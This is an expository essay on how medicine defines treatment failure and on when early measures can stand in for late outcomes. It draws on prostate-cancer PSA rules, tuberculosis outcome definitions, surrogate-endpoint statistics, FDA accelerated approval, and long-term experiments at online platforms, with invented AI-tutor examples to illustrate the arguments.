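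Backdating failure had a large effect on real results. *PSA After Radiation for Prostate Cancer* describes how Vicini and colleagues calculated the share of patients free of failure at three years, getting 71% with three years of follow-up and 44% with six. In *Modifying the American Society for Therapeutic Radiology and Oncology definition*, a study of 1,017 patients, Horwitz, Uzzo and colleagues (2003) moved the date of failure in steps from the backdated point to the third rise. The share free of failure at ten years fell from 64% to 39%. Among the men with long follow-up, it fell only from 48% to 39%, as one would expect if the problem came from men whose third rise had not yet happened.

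The Phoenix panel still let researchers use the ASTRO rule for men who had radiotherapy without hormone treatment, so that they could compare new results with a large body of older ones. Researchers who used it had to report results at two years less than their median follow-up. If the median was five years, for example, they would report results at three years.

### Checking the rules against later events

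Thames and colleagues tested how well 102 definitions of PSA failure predicted clinical failure in 4,839 men treated at nine institutions between 1986 and 1995. The median follow-up was 6.3 years. Four definitions did better than ASTRO's, including versions of the "nadir plus 2" rule that the Phoenix panel later chose. Thames and colleagues still judged the ASTRO rule accurate enough that published results probably did not need to be recalculated.

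The surgical cut-off of 0.2 did very badly in these men, flagging 91% of those who went on to clinical failure but also 91% of those who did not.

This test is partly circular. Thames and colleagues recorded a clinical failure if the cancer grew back or spread, but also if PSA passed 25 or a doctor started hormone therapy. Doctors often start hormone therapy because PSA is rising, so the outcome partly included the early measure it was supposed to check. *PSA After Radiation for Prostate Cancer* accepts that these two criteria are debatable, but defends them on the grounds that the men who received hormones early were the ones whose doctors most suspected failure. Leaving them out would have biased the test in another way.

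Researchers later compared the two rules using outcomes that do not depend on PSA, in 1,831 men with a median follow-up of 71 months. There were 460 failures (25%) under the ASTRO rule and 389 (21%) under the Phoenix rule. Distant metastases developed in 84 men, 48 men died of prostate cancer and 404 died of any cause. After adjustment for other risk factors, failure under either rule predicted metastasis and death from prostate cancer, but only failure under the Phoenix rule predicted death from any cause. In a randomised trial with 802 men, researchers judged 77 of 492 ASTRO failures to be false alarms, compared with 39 of 467 Phoenix failures.

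These results favour Phoenix, but they also show that a PSA failure is very different from the outcomes patients fear. At least 305 of the 389 men who failed under the Phoenix rule had no metastases by the end of follow-up, since only 84 men had metastases at all. *The contemporary management of prostate cancer* concludes that such measures help to predict survival but cannot replace it as an outcome. The same distinction matters when regulators approve a drug early based on a marker.

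### Too many alarms, or alarms that come too late

Radiotherapy has changed since 2005. Stereotactic treatment delivers a few large doses instead of many small ones and leaves PSA much lower, which suggests that the Phoenix threshold, a rise of 2 above the nadir, might be too high. Ma, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the definition of biochemical failure*, tested lower thresholds on 2,038 men from nine institutions. The Phoenix threshold produced 30.2% false positives. Thresholds of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 above the nadir produced 40.9%, 57.8% and 71.0%, and would have detected the true failures hardly any sooner.

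Ma and colleagues kept the threshold but added conditions on timing. They counted a rise as failure only if it reached 2 above the nadir at 18 months or later, or if PSA at 18 months was at least 2.6 times its level at six months. This cut false positives to 6.4%.

Timing helps because PSA can "bounce", or rise for a while and then fall again without treatment. *PSA Dynamics, Bounce, and Biochemical Recurrence Definitions After Low-Dose-Rate Brachytherapy* (Kahchiev, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on men who receive implants of radioactive seeds. About 30–50% of them have a bounce, which typically starts about a year and a half after treatment and lasts about a year. Bounces account for nearly half of the early rises that trigger the Phoenix rule. Men whose PSA bounces tend to have fewer recurrences than men whose PSA does not, so a sign of failure can appear in patients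 who are doing well. This may not hold for the largest bounces, which are the ones that trigger the rule. Kahchiev and colleagues suggest using the Phoenix rule for the first four years and a fixed limit of 0.2 after that, but they present this as a hypothesis to test and advise against using it in the clinic yet.

Other critics think that the rule detects recurrence too late. PSMA-PET, a newer scan, can show small recurrences by using a radioactive tracer that attaches to a protein on prostate cancer cells. Al-Khanaty, Hennes and colleagues (2026), in *Time for PHOENIX to rest in the ashes*, report that these scans detected recurrences in 54% of men with a PSA between 0.2 and 0.49, 80% between 0.5 and 0.99, and 88% between 1 and 1.99. They want a new definition that combines scans with how fast PSA rises. *Should we redefine the Phoenix criteria for biochemical recurrence after primary radiotherapy?*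 (2025) makes a similar case but calls for prospective studies first. The detection rates are uncertain, since *The contemporary management of prostate cancer* gives 45%, 59% and 75% for the same three ranges.

It is harder to show that patients benefit from earlier detection. Van Altena, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Prostate-specific Membrane Antigen Positron Emission Tomography Before Reaching the Phoenix Criteria*, studied 568 men in the Amsterdam area who had scans after radiotherapy. Of the 222 whose treatment had not yet failed under the Phoenix rule, 170 (76.6%) had visible lesions. Among men with lesions, 76% of those below the Phoenix threshold could still have local treatment, compared with 45% of those above it. The men below the threshold also lived longer.

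Lead-time bias may explain part of that last difference, as van Altena and colleagues acknowledge. If a scan finds a recurrence at month 30 that a blood test would have found at month 42, the patient lives 12 months longer after the discovery even if he dies on the same day. Doctors had chosen these men for scanning because they suspected a recurrence, so the 76.6% does not apply to everyone with a PSA below the threshold.

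The critics and the Phoenix panel may disagree partly because they use the word "failure" for different purposes. Maiya, in teaching slides on the Phoenix paper, stresses that the panel's definitions are for judging a treatment in a population and that clinical judgment should guide individual care. Someone comparing two treatments needs a rule that classifies patients the same way in every hospital and every year, whereas a doctor deciding whether to order a scan needs an early warning and can tolerate false alarms, because the scan will expose many of them. A single threshold is unlikely to be best for both. *Precision Diagnostics in Prostate Cancer*, a 2026 review, still gives Phoenix as the conventional definition after radiotherapy.

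### When a change of drugs counts as failure

Both PSA rules also record a failure if a doctor starts hormone therapy before PSA has met the formal criterion. In the two trials that Hamstra and colleagues analysed, 517 of the 1,181 failures under the ASTRO rule were of this kind. After five years, 74.6% of these men were alive, compared with 88.2% of those with three PSA rises. Survival was lower mainly because the cancer had already spread in some of the men given hormone therapy early, so the doctor's decision was a reasonable sign of failure.

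Tuberculosis strains that resist the standard drugs used to require 18 months or more of treatment, often with severe side effects. Under the World Health Organization's 2021 definitions, this treatment counts as failed if doctors have to stop it or permanently change the regimen, even if the only reason is a side effect. For a patient on an individually chosen mix of drugs, replacing two of them counts as a change of regimen.

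*Treatment outcomes and long-term relapse-free survival after multidrug-resistant tuberculosis treatment in Latvia* (Meier, Kukša and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule and three others to 1,299 adults who began treatment between 2005 and 2021. The first of the three, from the European research network TBnet, defines cure as clean laboratory cultures from six months onwards and no relapse within a year of finishing treatment. The second is the decision a Latvian national panel of experts makes about each patient's result. The third is based on whether patients were alive and free of tuberculosis two years after treatment ended.

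| Definition | Cured | Failed or relapsed | Died | Unknown or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO 2021 | 4.8% | 73.6% | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| TBnet | 53.1% | 7.7% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| National panel | 60.8% | 16.6% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Two years after treatment | 56.5% | 1.1% | 21.8% | 20.6% |

Drug changes because of side effects produced 81.5% of the WHO failures. Without that clause, 64.7% of the patients would have counted as cured.

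Meier and colleagues put long-term relapse-free survival at 76.9%, but this includes 265 people (20.4%) who completed treatment but whose later fate is unknown. Only 56.5% of patients were confirmed to be alive and free of the disease. Excluding everyone whose fate is unknown gives about 71%. All three figures are so far above the WHO result of 4.8% that it is plainly a poor guide to how the patients fared.

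The WHO rule is easier to defend as a judgment on the first regimen. A mix of drugs that most patients cannot tolerate has failed in an important sense, and health officials should want to know that without waiting two years. But readers are mistaken if they take "treatment failed" to mean that the patient stayed ill. An evaluator would make the same mistake by recording that an AI tutor had failed its pupils whenever the school replaced the underlying model, even if the pupils learned well throughout.

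Some of the Latvian failures may also have been misclassified. Meier and colleagues applied the rule years later to routine records, which did not consistently show how serious the side effects were, and they note that comparable European studies found higher success rates. But the rule distorts comparisons elsewhere too. In a study they cite of 16 European countries, the WHO cure rate was 39% where tuberculosis is common and 10% where it is rare, while TBnet's definition gave about 56–58% in both.

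The choice of definition even changed which treatment looked better. Compared with other patients, those who received at least three drugs that worked against their strain in laboratory tests had 6.5 times the odds of success under the WHO rule, but about a third lower odds under TBnet's. Meier and colleagues doubt that the extra drugs did harm and suspect that the sickest patients received different combinations. The WHO result is imprecise because so few patients met that definition of success. Even so, someone who saw only one analysis could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how to treat the disease.

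### How doctors settle on a definition

Specialists at a consensus conference review the data and agree on a definition, as they did for the ASTRO and Phoenix rules. This can end confusion quickly. Within a few years, the ASTRO rule was the most widely used definition of PSA failure after radiotherapy. But busy researchers tend to remember the rule and forget its conditions, and they may use it on patients whom the panel never considered. In *A critical analysis of the interpretation of biochemical failure*, Gretzer, Trock and colleagues (2002) applied the ASTRO rule to men who had had surgery. The estimated chance of being free of disease after 15 years rose from 68% to 90% for the same patients.

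A definition agreed at a conference is not binding. BC Cancer, the cancer agency of British Columbia, prefers a "Vancouver definition" of at least two successive PSA rises to 1.5 or more in its undated guideline *Definitions of Biochemical Relapse*. *Does Radiotherapy for the Primary Tumor Benefit Prostate Cancer Patients* uses the ASTRO rule on the grounds that the Phoenix definition could raise too many false alarms in men whose cancer has already spread. Urology Times (2024) reports that researchers who pooled trials with a median follow-up of 12 years had to work with inconsistent definitions of PSA failure.

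Members of a Delphi panel usually do not meet. They rate proposed definitions in an anonymous questionnaire, see a summary of how the others rated them, and rate them again, until enough of them agree or the planned rounds run out. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor. The organisers still have a lot of influence, because they choose the members, write the questionnaire and decide how much agreement is enough. People in the minority may also drop out between rounds, which makes the final agreement look stronger than it is. Even a well-run Delphi panel can only establish what its members think, so studies like the one with 1,831 men are needed to find out whether a given rise in PSA predicts death.

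Another problem is that trials of the same treatment often measure different things. A core outcome set addresses this with a short list of outcomes that every trial in a field should report, whatever else it measures. Its developers often choose the outcomes through a Delphi survey of patients and clinicians. *Variation in Antibiotic Treatment Failure Outcome Definitions* (Neill, Gillespie and Ahmed, 2022) shows why people want such lists. Across 36 studies of antibiotics for common infections, definitions of "treatment failure" used 41 different components, such as a new prescription, a hospital visit or death. Two trials in Pakistan compared the same drug with a placebo in children with pneumonia. One counted events including any death, hospital admission or new infection as failure, while the other counted only specific danger signs and a sinking-in of the lower chest wall.

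Neill and colleagues want a standard definition, and they note that other researchers have outlined a plan for a core outcome set for urinary infections. Such a set would help, but trial teams can ignore it, and an outcome like "recurrence of infection" may not specify which test to use or whether to check after 14 days or 42. HIV medicine offers a model for avoiding a single catch-all verdict, because specialists there agreed on two separate kinds of failure: a fall in immune cells and a virus that treatment does not suppress.

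Latvia's national panel took another approach and had experts judge each case. They could recognize when a change of drugs was sensible care. But the panel had no written criteria, so another group of experts might have decided differently. Its members also knew which treatment each patient had received, which trials often prevent by using blinded outcome committees.

### AI models trained on rival definitions

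Developers of medical AI must choose one of these definitions before they can train a model to predict failure. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-based prediction of tuberculosis treatment failure* (Kamulegeya, Nabatanzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies of such models and grouped them by their definition of failure.

A hypothetical patient shows how much the choice of definition matters. His cultures contain tuberculosis bacteria at month 2 and are clean from month 4 on. At month 5 his doctors replace two drugs that are damaging his hearing. At month 10 he moves abroad for work and stops treatment, but he stays healthy.

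| What the model predicts | Studies | Did this patient's treatment fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria still present at month 5 or later, or at the end of treatment | 11 | No |
| Any of several bad results, such as death, relapse or loss of contact | 7 | Yes, if loss of contact counts |
| Cultures not clean by a set month | 6 | Yes at month 2, no at month 5 or 6 |
| New drug resistance during treatment | 2 | No |
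| Treatment not completed | 2 | Yes |
| Other clinical results | 2 | Depends on the result |
| No explicit definition | 4 | Impossible to tell |

Kamulegeya and colleagues call the first definition "WHO-aligned", but it differs from the WHO rule that Meier and colleagues applied in Latvia. Under that rule, this patient's treatment failed at month 5 because of the drug change. Two developers could both say they followed the WHO and still train their models on opposite labels for this patient.

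Kamulegeya and colleagues combined results from the nineteen studies that reported enough data. The models' combined score for separating patients who failed from those who did not was 0.836, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Results varied widely between studies, and the researchers name inconsistent definitions as a main cause. They point out that a model that predicts who will stop attending relies heavily on social circumstances, while one that predicts persistent bacteria relies on drug resistance. A clinic cannot tell from an average of the two scores how well either model would work.

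The studies had weaknesses besides their definitions. Only eight of the 34 tested their model on outside data, and Kamulegeya and colleagues rated just one at low risk of bias overall. Yet they rated all 34 at low risk of bias for their handling of the outcome, even the four that never defined it, so a standard quality checklist can evidently overlook a missing definition.

They recommend that developers adopt standardised WHO definitions, which would make the models easier to compare, but the choice of WHO definition matters a great deal. If a developer trained a model on the Latvian records under the 2021 rule, about four in five of the failures in the data would be drug changes made because of side effects. The model might learn to predict these changes very accurately, but a doctor who read its output as the risk of staying ill would be badly misled.

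## Can an early measure stand in for a late outcome?

A doctor who interprets a predicted change of drugs as a predicted illness is assuming, without checking, that the two occur together. Early measures of AI deployments also need to be checked against the later outcomes they stand in for. Statisticians worked out what this check involves for drug trials, and technology companies have since tried it on hundreds of product changes.

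### Prentice's condition

Medical researchers in the 1980s often accepted an early measure in place of a late outcome because it was easier to record and correlated well with that outcome. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) set a stricter standard, under which an early measure counts as a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects the early measure is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the late outcome.

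Prentice then turned the definition into a condition that researchers can check. Once we know someone's early measure, learning which treatment they had should tell us nothing more about their late outcome. If W is the treatment, S the early measure and Y the late outcome, the condition is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

The left side is the probability of a late outcome for people with a given early measure and treatment. The right side is the probability for everyone with that early measure, whatever their treatment. Prentice was mostly concerned with events such as death, so the original equation uses the death rate at each moment and the whole history of the early measure up to then. The early measure must also be related to the outcome, because otherwise an irrelevant measurement could satisfy the equation.

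In the invented school, the condition means that two pupils with a homework mark of 80 should be equally likely to do well in the exam, whether they earned the mark with the AI tutor or at the homework club. This is doubtful if the pupil using the AI tutor needed a hint for every problem.

The condition applies to a measure and a treatment together, so an early measure that works for one treatment can fail for another. In Prentice's examples, blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs, but hardly in a trial of cholesterol drugs. Smoking might stand in for lung cancer in a trial of a class on quitting, but not in a trial of a pill meant to prevent cancer. By the same reasoning, a school cannot assume that homework marks will predict exam results under an AI tutor just because they did under human tutors.

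Prentice also shows how hard the condition is to meet in breast screening, where researchers wanted to count advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out almost never kill, but narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer are equally likely to die of it whether or not they had screening. Broadening the definition makes the second requirement harder to meet, because it takes in more of the smaller tumours, for which earlier detection may still improve survival. Similar questions arise when evaluators of AI in screening count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds.

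### Why correlation is not enough

Fleming and DeMets (1996) wrote in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." Consider a second invented school, whose records show that each extra homework mark adds half a mark to the exam a year later. The school brings in an AI tutor that raises every pupil's homework mark by 10, so the head teacher forecasts a gain of 10 × 0.5 = 5 exam marks. But pupils who use the tutor also stop working through hard problems on their own, which lowers each pupil's exam result by 8 marks and does not show in their homework. The tutor's true effect is 5 − 8 = −3 exam marks.

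| Pupils | Homework, club | Exam, club | Homework, tutor | Exam, tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 50 | 70 | 47 |
| Middling | 70 | 55 | 80 | 52 |
| Strong | 80 | 60 | 90 | 57 |
| Average | 70 | 55 | 80 | 52 |

Prentice's condition fails here because a pupil with a homework mark of 80 gets 60 in the exam after the club but 52 after the tutor. It fails even though homework marks predict exam marks perfectly within each group and the correlation across all six results is about 0.6, which most people would find reassuring. The head teacher can only see the failure once the exam results arrive, and homework marks were meant to avoid that wait.

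In a surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the early measure, and a better early measure goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia introduced the name in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007) and showed that the paradox can occur even when the early measure meets formal criteria that other statisticians had proposed.

The damage also depends on how the hidden harm grows, a point that *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* makes about drugs with fatal side effects. If every pupil loses the same 8 exam marks, a tutor that adds 20 homework marks still raises exam results by 2, because those homework marks are worth 10 exam marks. If pupils instead lose 0.8 exam marks for each homework mark gained, each homework mark gained lowers the exam result by 0.3 (0.5 − 0.8). The tutor with the best homework results then does the most harm, and a school that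 chose its vendor by homework marks would choose that tutor.

A hidden harm is only one way for the paradox to arise. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) analyses when it can happen, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises that analysis as three questions to ask about any proposed measure. One is whether the treatment might do harm by a route that bypasses the measure. Another is whether something else explains why the measure and the outcome go together. For example, conscientious pupils may do well in both homework and exams, in which case artificially raising a pupil's homework mark does little for the exam result. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) applies this to online services. Even if a product change affects people's long-term use only through their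 early use, a shared cause of both can make the forecast of long-term use too high. Early engagement may then rise while long-term retention falls.

An early measure can also mislead if the treatment improves it on average but worsens it for the people whose later outcome depends on it. Suppose a tutor raises homework marks by 16 for 150 strong pupils, whose exam results do not depend on homework, and lowers them by 8 for 50 weak pupils, who lose half an exam mark for each homework mark lost. The average homework mark rises by 10, but the weak pupils lose four exam marks each, so the average exam mark falls by one. The tutor affects exam marks only through homework in this example, and checking the two groups' homework marks separately would reveal the problem within weeks.

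### The heart drugs that suppressed the warning sign

The best-known real case involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. As Fleming and DeMets recount, people with irregular beats in the heart's lower chambers have almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart trouble. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed these beats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients whose irregular beats were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms, although no trial had shown that the drugs prevented deaths. Eventually more than 200,000 Americans a year took them.

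The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack, checked that a drug suppressed their irregular beats, and then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide parts early because too many patients were dying. According to the final count in Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, 63 of 755 patients on these two drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Later results showed that moricizine also increased the risk of death.

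The drugs had improved the early measure in the same patients they later killed, so recording heartbeats more carefully would not have exposed the danger. Other serious but non-fatal heart problems were about equally common in both groups, so they gave no warning either. Without a placebo group, a doctor whose patient died could easily have blamed the original heart disease. The researchers could not explain exactly how the drugs caused the deaths.

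Another example from Fleming and DeMets supports Prentice's claim that a measure's usefulness depends on the treatment. In 50 trials of diets, hormones and drugs that lower cholesterol, cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later Scandinavian trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and overall mortality by 30%. A patient who knew only that a treatment lowered cholesterol could not have predicted whether it would also lower overall mortality.

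### How often early approval turns out well

Fleming and DeMets chose their cases to illustrate failure, so those cases cannot show how common failure is. The FDA's accelerated approval programme is a better guide. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on an early measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that the FDA considers "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

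Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed up the 46 accelerated approvals that the FDA gave to cancer drugs between 2013 and 2017, each for one use of one drug. After more than five years, 20 of the 46 (43%) had shown a benefit, defined as longer survival or better quality of life, in confirmatory trials. Another 19 had not, and seven still had no results. Excluding those seven, the success rate is 51%.

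The FDA nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 (63%) to regular approval. At least nine indications therefore received regular approval without evidence that patients lived longer or better. This happened because, in many cases, the FDA accepted one early measure as confirmation of another. Liu and colleagues examined all 48 conversions of approvals granted from 2013 to 2023. Of these, 19 relied on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies), and seven on how many tumours shrank, in some cases together with how long the effect lasted. The remaining conversion followed a confirmatory trial with a negative result.

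Edward Cliff points out in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) that the FDA loses much of its leverage when it converts an accelerated approval to a regular one, because it then becomes harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug. An AI developer that promises a long study after launch may be in a similar position once customers depend on the product.

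The half of the drugs without a confirmed benefit were not necessarily useless, because a larger or longer trial might have found a benefit that the confirmatory trial missed. However, AACR also notes that some of the benefits counted may be too small to matter to patients. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable. It compares accelerated-approval drugs for solid tumours with existing treatments in ordinary practice, and reports better results for most of the drugs studied. Some of the research team work for the drug company Genentech, and such comparisons are weaker than randomised trials because doctors choose who gets the new drug. Still, someone with an advanced cancer and no good alternative may reasonably accept a drug with an even chance of helping.

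Many people take these drugs before the late outcome is known. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates that 178,708 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, received them during the early period. About 30,000 of these patients took a drug for a use that was later withdrawn. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers approvals from 1992 to 2022 and finds that half of the withdrawals took more than 3.8 years. Relying on early measures gets drugs that work to patients sooner, but other patients may spend years on a drug that does nothing for them.

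### Combining several early measures

One early measure can miss a lot, so economists often combine several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a method that works in three steps:

1. Take past records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the early measures. The formula can also use facts from before the treatment, such as age. The records do not need to show who received the treatment.
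2. Run an experiment with the new treatment, collect the early measures, and use the formula to predict the late outcome of every person in both groups.
3. Average the predictions in each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the estimated effect on the late outcome.

Suppose the second school had also given a short quiz that pupils took without help. In its past records, the best formula is

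predicted exam mark = 6 + 0.1 × homework mark + 0.7 × quiz mark

Homework now has a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, because the quiz more directly measures most of what good homework used to indicate. The club's pupils average 70 for homework and 60 in the quiz, so the formula predicts 6 + 7 + 42 = 55. The tutor's pupils average 80 and 55, so it predicts 6 + 8 + 38.5 = 52.5. The estimated effect is −2.5, close to the true −3 and far from the +5 estimated from homework alone.

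The index also weights each measure by how well it predicted exam results in the past, a judgment people would otherwise make by feel. If homework improved but quiz results got worse, the vendor would probably stress the homework, while a sceptical parent would probably stress the quizzes.

### How the assumptions fail

The index gives the right answer only if the comparison between the experiment's groups is fair and two other assumptions hold. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the other two assumptions are harder to secure.

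The first is full mediation, which means the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures in the index. Athey and colleagues call this surrogacy, and it is Prentice's condition applied to all the measures together. They use online advertising to show how it can fail. In past data from informative adverts, people who clicked were often interested in the product and went on to buy it. A clickbait advert gets many clicks from people with no interest in buying, so an index based on clicks overestimates sales. Adding time spent on the seller's website reduces the error, since people who feel tricked tend to leave.

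Long deployments create a more basic problem for this assumption. A pupil who uses the tutor for a year keeps receiving the treatment for eleven months after the four-week quiz, and the quiz cannot reflect what happens in those months. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, note that any permanent change to a digital service violates the classical assumption for this reason. Researchers can sometimes get around this with further assumptions about how effects develop, but adding more early measures won't fix it.

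Comparability, the other assumption, means that the early measures predict the outcome in the experiment as they did in the past records. It fails if the school's records come from before pupils had chatbots, when a homework mark of 80 was better evidence of understanding. It can also fail because people start to target the measure. One expert quoted by Sigerson and colleagues described a platform where activity on day 7 had predicted activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending users a notification every seven days, but day-7 activity would then no longer predict day-60 activity as it had before.

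Athey and colleagues derive expressions for both errors. The error from poor comparability depends on how wrong the prediction formula is in the new setting and on how much the treatment changes the early measures. If a tutor barely changed quiz marks, a bad formula would cause little error. The error from incomplete mediation depends largely on how much the treatment affects the outcome through routes that bypass the early measures.

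An evaluator with only the two usual datasets cannot test either assumption. The past records lack the treatment and the experiment lacks the late outcome, so neither dataset can be used to check how the treatment and the late outcome are related. If the outcome has no upper or lower limit and full mediation might fail, the data are consistent with an effect of any size in either direction.

### A test on job training

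Athey and colleagues tried the index on a case where they already knew the long-term effect. In the 1980s, California ran a job-training programme called GAIN for people on welfare and tested it by random assignment. Records covered the participants for 36 quarters, or nine years. In Riverside County, the programme raised the average employment rate over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

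The researchers hid Riverside's later results and built an index from 13,725 people in three other parts of California. They then tried to predict the nine-year effect from the early results in Riverside.

| Early data used | Forecast from the index | Forecast if the early effect simply continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 quarters | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 quarters | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
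| 12 quarters | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

With a year and a half of data, the index was almost exactly right, while the simple forecast was nearly double the true value because the programme's effect faded. The index did badly with only one quarter of data, so the method can shorten the wait considerably but not eliminate it.

Because they had the full records, Athey and colleagues could also check the assumptions. With six quarters of data, they found no sign that full mediation failed for employment, but comparability did fail, by about one percentage point. The estimate was still accurate. Without the assumption of full mediation, the same data would have been compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

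This result is encouraging, but the case was favourable because the early measures included employment itself, and the nine-year average they were meant to predict included the first six quarters. Few evaluators of AI systems can observe the first part of the late outcome. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a public library of indices that have passed such tests, so that a new job-training scheme could use one that worked for earlier schemes. No comparable library exists for AI tutors or companions, and the first entry would take years to produce.

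### Two weeks and two months at Netflix

Online platforms have the most practice with this problem. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, but the companies care about results over a quarter or a year.

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked the index on 200 Netflix experiments that tested 1,098 altered versions of the company's recommendation algorithms. They used data from each user's first 14 days to predict the same measure averaged over 63 days. About 95% of the time, the forecast and the actual 63-day result agreed on whether a version's effect was significantly positive, significantly negative or neither.

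That figure is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right just as often. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which make up more than a fifth of it.

The results for launch decisions are more informative. Suppose Netflix launches every version that shows a significant improvement. Of the versions it would have launched based on the 14-day forecast, 79% also showed a significant improvement at 63 days (the precision). The forecast would have led it to launch 65% of all the versions that showed a significant improvement at 63 days (the recall), and none that turned out to be significantly worse.

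Missing 35% of the good versions may be acceptable for Netflix. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the company would need about 53% more two-week experiments to find as many improvements, and shorter tests could make room for far more than that. This reasoning works when a missed improvement costs a little revenue and new ideas arrive regularly. It does not apply to injuries, because a platform cannot make up for a missed harm by testing more products.

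*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) extends the period to 18 months and uses revenue as the outcome. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. But choosing whom to target by revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between policies based on the index and policies based on actual long-term revenue had little statistical power.

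### When the short-term result points the wrong way

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (August 2026) draws on a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and long run. A team at Microsoft, for instance, could not find any experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other.

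Effects change in size more often. When Pinterest added badges, a form of alert, daily users first rose by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effect of playing more adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Even so, the experts found it hard to improve on the simplest forecast, which uses the short-term effect on a measure to predict the long-term effect on the same measure.

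The reversals they did know of were concentrated in three areas. The first was pricing, where Airbnb found that differences in how far ahead guests book can make a short test point the wrong way. The second was heavy monetisation in games, which brings in money quickly and then drives players away. The third was content quality, for which they had the most examples.

Facebook provided the clearest example. It removed several quality filters from the formula that ranks the feeds of some randomly chosen users. The filters against clickbait and "ad farms" mattered most. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active than users who still had the filters. A manager deciding at one month would have had good data in favour of removing the filters.

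Good changes can look bad at first for the same reason. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. When Facebook began sending only relevant notifications, people initially spent less time on the site, but after a year they spent more. Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately made its results worse for some users in an experiment. At first these users searched more to find what they wanted, which can look like enthusiasm, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

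It is harder to establish whether reversals are rare. The experts suspect that published examples exaggerate the problem, because a reversal makes a better story than a result that holds. But Sigerson and colleagues concede that systematic public evidence is scarce. Long experiments are expensive, so companies mostly reserve them for important changes, and teams tend to stop a test early if the early results look very bad. As a result, there is less evidence on how well early measures predict bad long-term effects than good ones.

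Reversals are probably rare when a company makes small adjustments to a familiar product, but that may not hold when an AI tutor replaces a homework club. The experts expect simple forecasts to do worse when a company launches a new product or radically changes an old one. They found the most reversals in the quality of what users see, which also changes when an AI system starts writing the answers.

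Companies that have finished many long experiments can use them to forecast the late effects of a new one. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and found evidence against both full mediation and comparability. They instead find past experiments whose effects developed similarly over the first 20 days, and use those experiments' effects at day 55 to forecast the new one's. This avoids assuming that the early measures carry the whole effect, but it requires a large stock of long experiments, and Sigerson and colleagues report that many organisations have too few.

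### Retention, revenue and injury

Nearly all of this platform evidence concerns outcomes that matter to the companies, such as whether people keep using a product and how much money it makes. "Late" often means about two months, and the two-year Facebook test is unusually long. The evidence shows that early activity is often a good guide to later activity, but not that anything a platform can record in two weeks is a good guide to whether people end up lonelier, less skilled or ill.

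Retention may even improve as some harms get worse. A person who has become dependent on a chatbot, for example, will score very well on retention. The Facebook result is ambiguous too. Users with weaker filters became less active, which the company had reason to regret, but the users may have been better off spending less time on a worse feed, or they may have lost touch with friends. Facebook could not tell which from activity data alone. It would have had to ask the users or follow some other part of their lives.

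People hurt by a product may also be missing from the data. Sigerson and colleagues point out that short experiments include too many highly active users and can miss people who do not visit during the test. Someone who gave up on a product after a bad experience in March will not appear in a two-week test in June. This causes a modest bias in an estimate of future revenue, but it could remove the most important cases from an estimate of harm.

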